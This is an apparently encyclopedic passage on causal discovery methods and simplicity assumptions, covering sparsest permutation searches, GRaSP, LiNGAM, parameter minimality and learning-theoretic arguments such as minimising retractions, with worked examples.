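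So when faithfulness fails detectably, the P-minimal graphs belong to at least two equivalence classes. TSP cannot move from one of these classes to another, because reversing a covered arrow keeps it in the same class, and dropping an arrow from a P-minimal graph cannot produce a Markovian graph, since that graph would entail more conditional independencies. If TSP starts at a P-minimal graph in the wrong class, it therefore returns a graph from that class. When faithfulness fails undetectably, TSP returns the false but faithful graph. The TSP assumption is therefore equivalent to faithfulness.

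The graph that TSP returns can also have more arrows than necessary. In the Nobel example, the true graph has four arrows, but the ordering IQ, recognition, school, networking gives a graph with five. This graph is P-minimal, so TSP can only move among graphs equivalent to it, which all have five arrows.

Solus and colleagues supported the mistaken claim with a list of five independences among five variables, for which TSP found the sparsest graph although that graph was not faithful. But no distribution has exactly those independences. The list says that variables 1 and 5 are independent given 2 and 3, and that variables 1 and 4 are independent given 2, 3 and 5. By the laws of probability, 1 and 5 must then also be independent given 2, 3 and 4, which the list omits. Solus and colleagues noted the omission but kept the example.

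They also argued that TSP can succeed when orientation faithfulness fails, but the new theorem rules this out too. Their argument requires swapping the last two variables in an ordering, which TSP could not do because the arrow this reverses is not covered.

### Allowing more moves

Their other search, the edge sparsest permutation search or ESP, can swap any two neighbouring variables in the ordering, provided that the number of arrows does not rise. This is enough to find the true graph in the Nobel example:

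| Ordering | Arrows | Independences the graph entails |
|---|---|---|
| IQ, recognition, school, networking | 5 | IQ and school, given recognition |
| IQ, recognition, networking, school | 5 | School and recognition, given IQ and networking |
| IQ, networking, recognition, school | 5 | The same |
| IQ, networking, school, recognition | 5 | The same |
| IQ, school, networking, recognition | 4 | The same, plus IQ and networking, given school |

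The first swap gives up one independence in exchange for another, which TSP can never do.

Lam and colleagues introduced a more general move, called a tuck, and a family of searches based on it called GRaSP. To tuck an arrow X → Y, move Y to just before X in the ordering. Any ancestors of Y that lie between them move ahead of X too, so that they still come before Y. Everything else keeps its order. The family has three members, which differ in the arrows they may tuck:

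- GRaSP0 tucks only covered arrows, and returns the same graph as TSP.
- GRaSP1 tucks an arrow from X to Y if no other directed path leads from X to Y, and returns the same graph as ESP.
- GRaSP2 tucks any arrow.

Each search begins where the one before it stopped, and none accepts a graph with more arrows. Allowing more moves therefore never makes the final graph denser.

GRaSP2 can reach the true graph from some orderings where ESP gets stuck. In the exercise example, exercise affects weight through appetite and through energy use, and the two effects cancel. The true graph has four arrows, but the ordering exercise, weight, appetite, energy use gives a graph with five. ESP can swap appetite and energy use, which still leaves five arrows, but its other moves would all give six, so it stops. GRaSP2 can tuck the arrow from weight to energy use, which moves both appetite and energy use ahead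 of weight and produces the true graph. This combines two swaps, the first of which would have added an arrow on its own. Lam and colleagues tried all 24 starting orderings for this pattern of independences, and GRaSP2 found the right class from every one.

The GRaSP2 assumption is therefore weaker than the ESP assumption, which is weaker than faithfulness. But the GRaSP2 assumption is stronger than unique frugality. In one five-variable example, the true graph has seven arrows and is uniquely frugal, but GRaSP2 returns a graph with eight arrows when started from at least one ordering.

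To see how often this matters, Lam and colleagues collected independence patterns for which the true graph is uniquely frugal but not faithful. They counted a search as successful only if it found the right class from every starting ordering.

| Patterns | Total | GRaSP0 (TSP) | GRaSP1 (ESP) | GRaSP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, normal distributions | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Four variables, discrete distributions | 84 | 0 | 79 | 84 |
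| Five variables, one pair made independent by cancellation | 61 | 0 | 19 | 49 |

The zeros for TSP follow from the theorem, but TSP can do better in practice. Solus and colleagues suggested running it from several orderings and keeping the sparsest result, so one good starting ordering is enough.

### Scale and accuracy

Even under faithfulness, TSP can be slow, because it has to visit every graph in the sparsest class before it can stop. Solus and colleagues therefore limited the number of successive reversals. They suggested a limit of about four, the average size of an equivalence class on up to ten variables. This may be too low for large sparse graphs, whose classes can be much bigger.

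They also proved that a version of TSP is uniformly consistent for linear models with normal noise, if the nonzero partial correlations do not shrink too fast and the starting graph is sparse. Their result requires the number of variables to grow more slowly than the sample size, whereas Kalisch and Bühlmann's result for the PC algorithm allows the number of variables to grow as any fixed power of the sample size.

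Lam and colleagues tested GRaSP2 on simulated linear models with normal noise. They replaced the count of arrows with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that balances fit against the number of parameters. They limited the searches to at most three covered tucks in a row and only one tuck of any other kind. Their theorems about exact distributions concern searches without these limits.

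The standard setting had 60 variables, an average of six neighbours each and 1,000 samples. Other runs varied these from 20 to 100 variables, two to ten neighbours and 200 to 100,000 samples. Arrow strengths were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so weak arrows and near-cancellations were common. GRaSP2 was more accurate than PC and a fast version of greedy equivalence search, both at finding adjacencies and at directing arrows. The other methods became much less accurate as the graphs became denser, and they did not approach the right answer as the sample grew, although all of them are pointwise consistent under faithfulness.

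Every method took less than two minutes on average on a laptop, but GRaSP2's running time grew exponentially with both the number of variables and the density. Lam and colleagues also ran GRaSP2 on published test data for a rival method, Triplet A*. Between 96% and 98% of the adjacencies GRaSP2 found were real, and it found at least 98% of the real ones, in about seven seconds or less. They acknowledge that Triplet A* may be at least as accurate, but Triplet A* was too slow to finish their simulations.

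A successful search can still give a wrong graph, as Lam and colleagues found with their one real dataset. The data covered six variables from a wind-tunnel experiment on aircraft wing noise. GRaSP2 found the same graph as the exhaustive search, but this graph made the wing's angle an effect of other variables, although the experimenters had set the angle themselves. Lam and colleagues suggest that unmeasured variables might explain the error.

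Researchers willing to assume faithfulness can work on much larger problems. In 2017, Joseph Ramsey and colleagues described a fast version of greedy equivalence search for a million variables or more. The GRaSP2 simulations went up to 100 variables, and the exhaustive search, which assumes only unique frugality, went up to about nine.

Later methods that search over orderings include BOSS (2023) and FLOP (2026). FLOP searches for the ordering and parent sets with the best BIC score. Kugler and colleagues note that its designers found no substantial loss of accuracy when the noise was not normally distributed. In the 50-variable comparison described earlier, FLOP did better than DirectLiNGAM on random graphs but worse on chains without colliders.

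### Which extra tests can reveal an error

A search uses only some of the possible independence tests, and the graph it returns predicts the results of many others. Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, ask which of these redundant tests are worth running. Some of the predicted results follow from the earlier tests by the laws of probability, so testing them is unlikely to reveal a mistake. Others follow only if the distribution matches some graph, and testing these is a much better check.

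For example, suppose tests show that X1 and X2 are independent but that Y depends on each of them. PC would infer the collider X1 → Y ← X2, which predicts two further dependences:

- X1 and Y are dependent given X2. This has to be true whatever the graph. If they were independent given X2, then X1, which is also independent of X2, would be independent of X2 and Y together. It would therefore be independent of Y, which the tests have already ruled out.
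- X1 and X2 are dependent given Y. This can be false. Suppose Y is a school record that lists a pupil's maths grade and sprint time. Tutoring (X1) affects only the grade, and athletics training (X2) affects only the time. Tutoring and training then stay independent given the record, so faithfulness fails.

Only testing whether X1 and X2 are independent given Y could reveal this failure. Conservative PC runs this kind of test before it orients an edge.

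The distinction matters particularly for searches over orderings. When a graph is built from an ordering, every independence it entails follows from the tests used to build it, provided that every combination of values has positive probability. Confirming more of these independences can therefore make the graph look better supported than it is. Faller and Janzing also show that the laws behind these implications hold approximately. If one test misses a weak dependence, other tests may repeat the mistake, because the dependences they look for are also weak. A useful check has to look for a dependence that the graph predicts but the earlier results do not guarantee.

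The sparsest permutation algorithm has a built-in check on some test errors, because different orderings use different tests. It can correct a false finding of independence if every graph that relies on that finding needs more arrows than the true graph. In the Nobel example, it would correct the error if IQ and school were weakly dependent given recognition and the test missed the dependence. Hesslow's example would not be corrected, because the mistaken graph has fewer arrows than the true one.

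## Razors defined by functional form or parameter count

The structural razors rely on independences, so even faithfulness narrows the candidate graphs only to a Markov equivalence class. If X and Y are associated, for example, X → Y and Y → X both remain possible. A razor that restricts the equations that generate the data can sometimes decide between them.

*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) introduced the best-known razor of this kind, usually called LiNGAM. It assumes that causes form no loops, that each variable is a linear function of its parents plus a noise term, and that the noise terms are independent of each other and not normally distributed. Independent noise terms rule out unmeasured common causes. Under these assumptions, the distribution determines the whole graph, including the direction and strength of every arrow.

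### Residuals in the wrong direction

Suppose a firm's advertising affects its sales, and measure both from their typical levels. Advertising is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and

Sales = Advertising + U,

where U is independent of advertising and has the same distribution.

The residual is what remains of one variable after we subtract the best linear prediction of it from the other. If we predict sales from advertising, the residual is U, which is independent of advertising. If we predict advertising from sales, the best prediction is half of sales, and the residual is

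Advertising − Sales/2 = (Advertising − U)/2.

This residual is uncorrelated with sales but not independent of them. When sales are 0, the residual can be anywhere from −1 to 1. When sales are 1.8, advertising and U must both be at least 0.8, so the residual must be between −0.1 and 0.1. Only the arrow from advertising to sales gives an independent residual, so LiNGAM selects that arrow.

If advertising and U were normal, the residual would be independent of the regressor in both directions, because jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) uses, states that if two sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be normal. Advertising and U both appear in sales and in the wrong-way residual, so that residual can be independent of sales only if both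 are normal. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the same calculation for a linear effect of any nonzero size.

With more variables, DirectLiNGAM looks for one that is independent of the residuals from regressing each of the others on it. It places that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its effects from the others, and repeats the search on the residuals.

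Shimizu and colleagues' original method instead used independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. It recovers the noise terms, but not their scale or which variable each belongs to. In the example, it might return 3 × Advertising and 2 × Sales − 2 × Advertising. The first contains only advertising, so it must be advertising's noise term, and the second must belong to sales. Dividing the second by 2 gives U = Sales − Advertising, so the effect of advertising on sales is 1.

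### Cancellation without faithfulness

LiNGAM does not assume faithfulness, so it can find the right graph even when effects cancel. In Hesslow's example, with the earlier numbers, the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel and leave

- Pregnancy = −0.5 × Pills + U
- Thrombosis = 0.4 × U + V.

Faithfulness, P-minimality and frugality all select the false collider Pills → Pregnancy ← Thrombosis. If that graph were true, predicting pregnancy from thrombosis would leave a residual independent of thrombosis. The actual residual is

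−0.5 × Pills + 0.88 × U − 0.3 × V,

which has both U and V in common with thrombosis. Unless both are normal, the residual depends on thrombosis, and LiNGAM rejects the collider. It then recovers the true graph, including the pill's direct effect of 0.2.

Researchers can also replace the assumption about the shape of the noise with one about its size. Ni describes a result that linear models with normal noise are identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. In a chain X → Y → Z where each effect is 1 and each noise term has a variance of 1, the three variables have variances of 1, 2 and 3, so X must come first because it has the smallest variance. But this ordering depends on the units. If we measured X in units a tenth as large, its variance would be 100, and the same rule would no longer put it first.

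### Additive noise models

Nonlinear effects can also reveal the direction of an arrow, even if the noise is normally distributed. In an additive noise model, each variable can be any function of its parents, plus a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms.

For example, suppose Y = X² plus a little noise, and X is spread evenly around 0. Subtracting X² from Y leaves only the noise, which is independent of X. In the other direction, X is close to one of two widely separated values when Y is large, and close to 0 when Y is small. Subtracting any function of Y from X shifts the two possible values equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the residual still depends on Y.

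Linear effects with normal noise are the best-known exception. For models that avoid the exceptions, *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) extends the result to graphs with many variables. Ni describes one way to find such a graph. The method predicts each variable from all the others and finds one whose residual is independent of them. It places that variable last in the causal order, removes it, and repeats the process with the remaining variables. Finally, it deletes unnecessary arrows.

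This approach needs only SGS-minimality, not faithfulness. Without some such assumption, the function for a variable might not depend on one of that variable's parents. The arrow from that parent would then make no difference to the data, and no method could detect it.

### When the assumed form is wrong

A restriction on the equations can also select the wrong causal direction. Suppose sales determine advertising. Sales vary between −2 and 2, and values near 0 are the most common. The firm chooses its advertising budget at random from a range centred on half of sales. The range is 2 wide when sales are 0 and narrows steadily to 0 as sales approach either extreme.

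If the probability density of sales also falls steadily to 0 at both extremes, this process gives the same joint distribution as the earlier one. LiNGAM would again return Advertising → Sales, and more data would not correct the error. The true process violates LiNGAM's assumptions because the amount of noise in advertising depends on sales, but nothing in the data reveals this.

Other failures are detectable. If the season affects both advertising and sales but isn't measured, the residuals usually depend on the predictor in both directions, so neither direction fits LiNGAM's assumptions. But Ni points out that normally distributed confounding can be indistinguishable from a direct effect. If the season and advertising's own noise are normal but the noise in sales is not, LiNGAM can infer that advertising affects sales when it has no effect.

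Ni also warns that a poorly fitted curve can leave residuals that depend on the cause even when the model has the right causal direction, and that nearly normal noise gives little information about direction in a limited sample. Shimizu and colleagues provide tests of whether the whole model fits, but say that only controlled experiments can verify it.

Weakening the assumption about noise makes another assumption necessary. *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* (2026) requires only that the average residual be the same at every value of the cause. But in the advertising example, the wrong-way residual also averages 0 at every level of sales, so this test cannot distinguish the two directions. The method therefore has to rule out such coincidences, much as faithfulness rules out effects that cancel.

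### Discrete data

For categorical variables, an equation of unrestricted form doesn't show which variable is the cause. Ni explains that one can reproduce any joint distribution of X and Y by drawing X first and then using an independent random number to choose Y with the right probabilities, or by doing the same with Y first. To infer a direction, researchers have to restrict the mechanism, for instance by limiting how many values the noise can take. Some restrictions that work for variables with several categories don't work when there are only two.

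Causal direction can be easier to identify with counts. A Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period, has a variance equal to its mean. Suppose a shop's daily number of visitors is Poisson with a mean of 4, and the number of enquiries is Poisson with a mean equal to that day's number of visitors. Enquiries then have a mean of 4 but a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, so their overall distribution isn't Poisson. If each variable is Poisson given its causes, visitors must be the cause and enquiries the effect. But Ni notes that hidden causes or the wrong choice of distribution can also make the variance larger than a Poisson model predicts.

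Deng and Aragam (2025), in *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data*, avoid such restrictions. They show that if every combination of values has positive probability, each ordering of the variables has a graph and a set of probabilities that reproduce the distribution exactly. Among these graphs, they look for the one with the fewest arrows. But a discrete model with fewer arrows can have more free parameters, so the number of arrows may not be the right measure of simplicity.

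### Parameter minimality

The free parameters of a model are the numbers needed to specify its distribution. A Markovian graph is parameter minimal if no other Markovian graph needs fewer free parameters. Unique parameter minimality adds that all parameter-minimal graphs are Markov equivalent. Lam found that earlier work on causal discovery had not seriously analysed this razor, although widely used scores depend on it.

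Parameter minimality depends on both the structure of the graph and the parametric form of the distribution. The graph determines which parents each variable has, and the form of the distribution determines how many parameters those parents require. If the distribution belongs to no specified family, the number of parameters is undefined.

In a linear model with normal noise, each arrow has one coefficient, and the number of noise variances is the same for every graph. The graph with the fewest arrows therefore has the fewest parameters, so parameter minimality is the same as frugality.

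For discrete variables, one needs a separate set of probabilities for every combination of the parents' values. A variable with r possible values needs

(r − 1) × (number of combinations of its parents' values)

parameters. The last probability in each set is not free, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no parent needs two parameters, and one with four such parents needs sixteen. The number of parameters therefore depends on where the arrows go as well as on how many there are.

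### Thirty-seven parameters or thirty-five

Lam gives an example in which the two counts disagree. Its variables are the pill (X1), diabetes (X2), smoking (X3), pregnancy (X4) and stroke (X5). The first four have two values each, and stroke has three, which we can think of as none, minor and major.

In the first graph, G0, the pill affects pregnancy, and the pill, pregnancy, diabetes and smoking all affect stroke. In the second, G1, diabetes and smoking affect stroke, and the pill, diabetes, smoking and stroke all affect pregnancy.

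| Variable | Parents in G0 | Parameters | Parents in G1 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, pill | None | 1 | None | 1 |
| X2, diabetes | None | 1 | None | 1 |
| X3, smoking | None | 1 | None | 1 |
| X4, pregnancy | X1 | 2 | X1, X2, X3, X5 | 24 |
| X5, stroke | X1, X2, X3, X4 | 32 | X2, X3 | 8 |
| Total | 5 arrows | 37 | 6 arrows | 35 |

Both graphs are Markovian because Lam chose probabilities that make the pill's effects on stroke cancel for every combination of diabetes and smoking. For one such combination, the probability of a particular stroke outcome is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25 without the pill and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.25 with it. Each sum has one term for each value of pregnancy. The numbers are not meant to be medically realistic.

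G0 is uniquely frugal and G1 is uniquely parameter minimal. A search that counts arrows would therefore choose G0, while one that uses BIC would choose G1 in a large enough sample. The BIC score is

2 × log-likelihood − (number of parameters) × log(sample size).

Both graphs can reproduce the distribution exactly, so the first term differs little between them in large samples. The penalty is lower for G1 by 2 × log(sample size), which is about 14 points for 1,000 people and 28 for a million. More data would therefore strengthen the preference for G1, in which strokes cause pregnancy.

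A doctor would reject G1 immediately, but Lam points out that without a doctor's background knowledge it is not clear which graph is preferable, and a process with either graph could have produced the data.

Counting parameters can also distinguish between graphs with the same number of arrows. In the detonator example, the true chain and a false collider have equally many arrows. Pressing has three values and the other variables have two, so the chain needs 8 parameters and the collider needs 10. Parameter minimality therefore eliminates the collider, although it cannot separate the chain from its equivalents.

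### The order of strength

Lam compares thirteen razors by asking whether every graph that satisfies one must also satisfy another. The table shows which razors imply which others for discrete variables with unrestricted probabilities. Each razor implies those listed beside it and everything they imply.

| Razor | Next weaker razors |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, equivalent to unique P-minimality | Restricted faithfulness |
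| Restricted faithfulness (adjacency and orientation faithfulness together) | Adjacency faithfulness, orientation faithfulness, unique frugality, unique parameter minimality |
| Adjacency faithfulness | Frugality, triangle faithfulness |
| Unique frugality | Frugality |
| Unique parameter minimality | Parameter minimality |
| Frugality | P-minimality |
| Parameter minimality | P-minimality |
| P-minimality | SGS-minimality |
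| SGS-minimality | Markov condition |
| Orientation faithfulness | Markov condition |
| Triangle faithfulness | Markov condition |
| Markov condition | None |

The stroke example shows that neither frugality nor parameter minimality implies the other. In the detonator example, the collider satisfies adjacency faithfulness but has two more parameters than the chain, so adjacency faithfulness does not imply parameter minimality.

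Parameter minimality implies P-minimality because equivalent graphs have the same number of parameters. Suppose a covered arrow joins variables with a and b values, and their shared parents have c combinations of values. The two variables together need

(a − 1)c + (b − 1)ac = c(ab − 1)

parameters. The result is the same if a and b change places, so reversing the arrow makes no difference. Deleting an arrow always reduces the number. By Chickering's theorem, one can turn any Markovian graph that is not P-minimal into another Markovian graph by reversing covered arrows and deleting at least one arrow. The new graph has fewer parameters, so the original was not parameter minimal.

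Restricted faithfulness implies unique parameter minimality for a different reason. Lam divides a graph's parameters into groups, one for each pairing of a variable with a subset of its parents. If a graph satisfies restricted faithfulness, every other Markovian graph contains all of its groups, and any Markovian graph outside its equivalence class contains at least one more.

### Overfitting and computation

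The usual argument for counting parameters is that a model with too many can overfit, fitting accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. Lam accepts this as a reason to prefer BIC when overfitting is the main concern. But the argument is about estimating a distribution, and the best graph for that purpose may not be the true one. In the stroke example, having two fewer parameters would improve the estimates only slightly, but choosing the wrong graph would completely change the predicted effect of preventing a stroke.

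Counting arrows requires less computation than calculating BIC. It also works when no family of distributions seems suitable, because researchers can build graphs using general tests of independence and then count the arrows. Lam therefore does not recommend one count for every purpose. Researchers should recognise that choosing a score also means choosing a razor.

The number of parameters also depends on how finely researchers record each variable. In Lam's construction, two of the three stroke outcomes are equally likely whatever the values of the other variables, so merging them leaves the pattern of independences unchanged. But with only two values for stroke, G0 needs 21 parameters and G1 needs 23, so the BIC ranking reverses and G0 scores better than G1.

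The same problem arises in the earlier four-variable thrombosis example, where the true graph and its rival tie on arrows. With two grades of thrombosis and two values for every other variable, the true graph needs 9 parameters and the rival 10. With three grades, both need 13. With four, the true graph needs 17 and the rival 16.

This makes it hard to interpret parameter minimality as a general claim about causal structure, because adding a grade to a hospital's records does not change what causes thrombosis.

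### Independences of unequal weight

Parameter minimality also raises a problem for Forster and colleagues' argument that frugal graphs are the most informative. They count one basic independence for each missing arrow, but Lam objects that some independences place more constraints on the probabilities than others. If X1, X2 and X3 each have two values, the independence of X1 and X2 requires one equality between probabilities, while their independence given X3 requires two, one for each value of X3.

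In the stroke example, a complete graph needs 47 parameters. G0 has five missing arrows, which together impose 10 equalities and leave 37 parameters. G1 has only four missing arrows, but they impose 12 equalities and leave 35. The independence of stroke and the pill given diabetes and smoking accounts for eight of those 12, two for each of the four combinations of diabetes and smoking.

Counting equalities may also give a reason to believe the graph with fewer parameters. If G0 is true, the eight equalities that make stroke independent of the pill are coincidences, because G0 does not entail them. If G1 is true, the six equalities that make pregnancy independent of diabetes and smoking given the pill are coincidences. Parameter minimality selects G1, which requires fewer coincidences.

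This resembles the argument that exact cancellation is improbable, and has the same weakness. If some process balanced the pill's effects in every group, it would produce all eight equalities together. They would then not be separate coincidences, and their number would be little help in deciding which graph is true.

### Fewest changes of mind

Another defence of simplicity comes from learning theory, which studies how methods approach the truth as evidence accumulates. Kelly (2005) argues in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* that the standard justifications for preferring simple theories are wishful, circular or irrelevant, and proposes instead that a good method should minimise the number of times investigators change their minds before reaching the truth.

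For example, suppose two variables look independent in a small sample. An investigator who starts with no arrow between them may have to add one if a larger sample reveals a weak association, which is one reversal. An investigator who starts with an arrow must eventually drop it if the variables keep looking independent, because keeping it would be a permanent error if there is in fact no arrow. If a weak association then appears, the investigator must restore the arrow, which is a second reversal.

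When investigators are learning a causal graph, this standard favours the fewest direct connections that explain the observed correlations. It favours the fewest free parameters when they already have a graph and are adding relationships that hold only in some contexts. Suppose the pill and smoking are the only causes of stroke, and each of the three variables has two values. A full model needs four probabilities of stroke, one for each combination of pill use and smoking. If the pill makes a difference only among smokers, three probabilities are enough, but the graph still has two arrows.

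Learning theory therefore supports both counts, for different problems. It does not show in either problem that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true. An investigator who starts with the simpler graph may be wrong for a long time, but can expect fewer reversals in the worst case.

### How people judge simplicity

Psychological experiments do not settle which count matches ordinary judgement either. The experiments mentioned earlier, in which people judged simplicity by the number of causes, support counting arrows. In one of them, even preschool children were sensitive to how simple a causal explanation was. But adults also consider frequency, so evidence that a more complicated explanation is more probable can override their preference for fewer causes.

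In 2017, Michael Pacer and Tania Lombrozo distinguished two ways to count the causes in an explanation. "Node simplicity" counts all of them, while "root simplicity" counts only those that the explanation leaves unexplained. They found that people's preferences followed root simplicity.

This result fits poorly with counting arrows. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. One explanation is that a virus caused both an infection, which caused the fever, and an inflammation, which caused the rash. This explanation has four arrows but only one unexplained cause. Another is that two unrelated diseases each caused one symptom, which takes only two arrows but leaves two causes unexplained. Root simplicity favours the virus, whereas counting arrows favours the two diseases.

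In 2018, Thomas Blanchard, Lombrozo and Shaun Nichols reported evidence for parameters rather than arrows, finding that people's judgements of causal explanations were consistent with a penalty for free parameters. Lam concludes that the experimental results are too limited to decide between the two. Even a clear result would show only how people choose explanations, not that the explanations they prefer are more often true.

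## Are razors rules of method or claims about the world?

A razor can be read as a rule about which graphs to reject or as a claim about the true graph. Lam includes both readings in the definition of each structural razor, first describing a property that a graph may have and then stating the assumption that the true graph has it. Lam usually uses "razor" to mean the assumption. But researchers do not always believe the assumptions they use, and some kinds of razor are easier to believe than others.

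A parametric razor is a claim about the process that generated the data. Researchers who use LiNGAM, for example, assume that the process has linear effects and non-normal noise, and this assumption can be true or false. But a false parametric razor can still be a useful rule, as FLOP's accuracy on data with non-normal noise showed.

Algorithmic razors are at the other extreme. The ESP assumption is that a search which swaps neighbouring variables will reach the true equivalence class from every starting order. This holds for only some systems, so in a weak sense it is a claim about the world. But it depends on which moves a programmer allowed, and a biologist would have no reason to expect living cells to satisfy it. The TSP assumption is easier to interpret only because it is equivalent to faithfulness.

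Most of the dispute is about structural razors. Some philosophers defend them as good policy for an investigator who knows nothing about the true graph, and others look for facts about causes that would make the razors true.

### Razors that always leave a candidate

Lam calls a razor "always realizable" if, for every distribution, at least one graph satisfies it. The Markov condition, orientation faithfulness, SGS-minimality, P-minimality and frugality meet this definition. Frugality does because some Markovian graph must have the fewest arrows. Faithfulness, adjacency faithfulness, triangle faithfulness and unique frugality are not always realizable, since each rules out every graph for some distributions.

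An always realizable razor can be used as a rule with any data. As a claim about the world, it excludes no distribution, so observational data alone can never refute it. Faithfulness does exclude some distributions. Anyone with two fair coins and a simple circuit can build a bell that rings more often when the coins differ. The true graph of that system is unfaithful, so faithfulness is false as a universal claim.

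One can therefore split the claim that the true graph is faithful into two parts:

- some graph is faithful to the distribution;
- the true graph is P-minimal.

Faithfulness is equivalent to P-minimality together with an assumption that Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, call "quasi-faithfulness". Quasi-faithfulness concerns only the distribution, so researchers can check it with independence tests, but no distribution can refute P-minimality. Following Zhang's earlier paper, Lin and Zhang conclude that P-minimality is the part of faithfulness that needs a methodological defence. They suggest reading it as a preference for theories that explain as many independences as possible, rather than as a metaphysical principle. They add that a preference can sound reasonable without helping anyone find the truth, so defenders of this one have to show that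 it helps.

### Conclusions that reverse as data accumulate

As described earlier, Kelly defends simplicity on the grounds that starting with the simpler hypothesis minimises the worst-case number of times investigators must change their minds. In *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012) apply this idea to the direction of arrows. They first prove that some reversals are unavoidable.

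The near-cancelling version of Hesslow's example shows how a reversal can happen. The pill and thrombosis have a correlation of only 0.01. Suppose researchers also record a gene that slightly affects thrombosis and nothing else, with a correlation of 0.002. As the sample grows, the tests will usually lead to these conclusions:

| Women in the sample | What the tests find | Arrow between pregnancy and thrombosis |
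|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | The pill and thrombosis look independent, and the gene looks unrelated to everything | Thrombosis → Pregnancy |
| 200,000 | The pill and thrombosis are associated | Direction unknown |
| 5 million | The gene is associated with thrombosis but not with pregnancy | Pregnancy → Thrombosis |

In the first row, pregnancy looks like a collider between the pill and thrombosis. In the second, all three are adjacent, so the independences no longer determine a direction. In the third, thrombosis is a collider between the gene and pregnancy. Pregnancy has a substantial effect on thrombosis throughout, so the early mistake does not come from a weak arrow between them.

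Kelly and Mayo-Wilson measure such changes by "retractions in chance". If a method's probability of giving some answer falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as the sample grows, that counts as 0.9 of a retraction. They prove that if k of the measured variables are unconnected to the rest, then for any pointwise consistent method and any chosen arrow, some distribution arbitrarily close to the original leads the method to make almost k full retractions or more about that arrow. The theorem covers linear models with normal noise and discrete variables with unrestricted probabilities, and it holds even when the true graph is always faithful.

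The proof repeats a simple argument about testing whether an average is exactly zero. If the average is zero, a consistent method must answer "zero" with high probability once the sample is large enough. If the average is instead some tiny positive number, samples of that size look almost the same, so the method will probably still answer "zero". But with enough further data, it must change its answer. In the causal version, each change adds a connection too weak to have shown up before, and the new connection can reverse an old arrow.

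Waiting for more data before drawing the first conclusion does not help, because the theorem applies for any starting sample size. Switching to a Bayesian method or one that scores whole graphs does not help either. One could assume strong faithfulness, but Kelly and Mayo-Wilson consider assumptions stronger than faithfulness unrealistic. Methods that use nonlinear effects or non-normal noise can avoid reversals only by drawing no conclusion until the data depart noticeably from a linear model with normal noise.

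No consistent method can avoid retractions, so one proposal is to judge methods by how few they make. On this account, the methods that minimise retractions are exactly those that systematically prefer simpler graphs, because a method that draws an arrow too early may later have to remove it, adding a retraction to the unavoidable ones.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson illustrated this with a simulated linear model and 100 trials at each sample size. As the sample grew, the methods first found the right direction for one arrow, then reversed it, then returned to the right direction. Conservative PC and greedy equivalence search both came close to the minimum of two full retractions, although a few of the model's numbers had to be adjusted before greedy equivalence search fully reversed the arrow. PC made an extra partial retraction at about 10,000 cases. In about a third of trials at that size, it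 missed a dependence and inferred a collider, although the opposite direction fitted the data equally well and was just as simple. By this standard, PC was wrong to choose between equally simple graphs before the data favored one.

This argument supports the rule without assuming that true graphs are simple. But it counts changes of mind, not errors or their consequences. A doctor with data on 1,000 women wants to know whether the present arrow is right. The theory shows only that another policy would have a higher maximum number of reversals. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson accept that, without stronger assumptions, no method can be reliable here at a given sample size.

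### What the best achievable method must do

In *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, Lin and Zhang (2020) use a different standard for their proof, which concerns the cases in which a method can find the truth at all. A method converges for a given graph and distribution if its chance of returning the right equivalence class approaches 1 as the sample grows. No method converges in every case, because two graphs that are not equivalent can generate the same distribution. The coin data, for example, could come from two real coins, whose graph is a collider, or from the coin machine, and a method that finds the right graph in one case must fail in the other.

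Since every method must fail somewhere, Lin and Zhang ask where it should fail. The volume argument for faithfulness does not settle this, because unfaithful cases are negligible but so are many other sets of cases. One could design a method that converges for the coin machine and for every faithful case except the coins, and it too would fail only on a negligible set.

They therefore look for the best combination of standards that some method can meet, and propose three:

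- **Almost everywhere:** the cases where the method fails form a "nowhere dense" set, so within any small region of cases there is a smaller region where it never fails.
- **Maximal domain:** no other method converges in all the same cases and in some others as well.
- **Local uniformity:** wherever the method converges, it also converges uniformly for all sufficiently similar distributions with the same graph, so that a single sample size can make errors rare for all of them.

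They prove that some method meets all three standards at once, and that any such method must converge whenever the true graph is faithful. The proof assumes the Markov condition, independent observations from one distribution, and a fixed, finite set of variables with finitely many values each, but it does not assume that the true graph is faithful. The goal is to find the equivalence class, so the result does not cover methods like LiNGAM, which assume more about the equations and find individual arrows.

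The coin machine shows why the unusual method above fails the third standard. Suppose a method meets the first and third standards and converges on the machine's graph when the machine's influences cancel exactly.

1. By local uniformity, it must also converge on the machine's graph for every distribution close enough to the original one, as long as the machine produces it.
2. The collider can generate the original distribution too. By the first standard, there is a distribution as close as one likes to the original that the collider can generate and for which the method converges on the collider.
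3. The machine's graph is complete, so it can generate this second distribution as well. By step 1, the method must return the machine's graph for it. By step 2, it must return the collider.

The data are the same in both cases, so the method cannot do both. The same reasoning applies whenever the true graph is not P-minimal, because another Markovian graph then entails more independences, and the true graph can generate every distribution that the other graph can.

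A stronger version of the theorem divides the cases into three groups. Lin and Zhang state it using unique P-minimality, which they took to be weaker than faithfulness. Lam and colleagues later proved the two equivalent, which simplifies the result:

| True graph | Methods that meet all three standards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Must converge | Two coins and the number of heads |
| P-minimal but not faithful | Some converge and some do not | Two fair coins and the bell |
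| Not P-minimal | Must fail | The coin machine |

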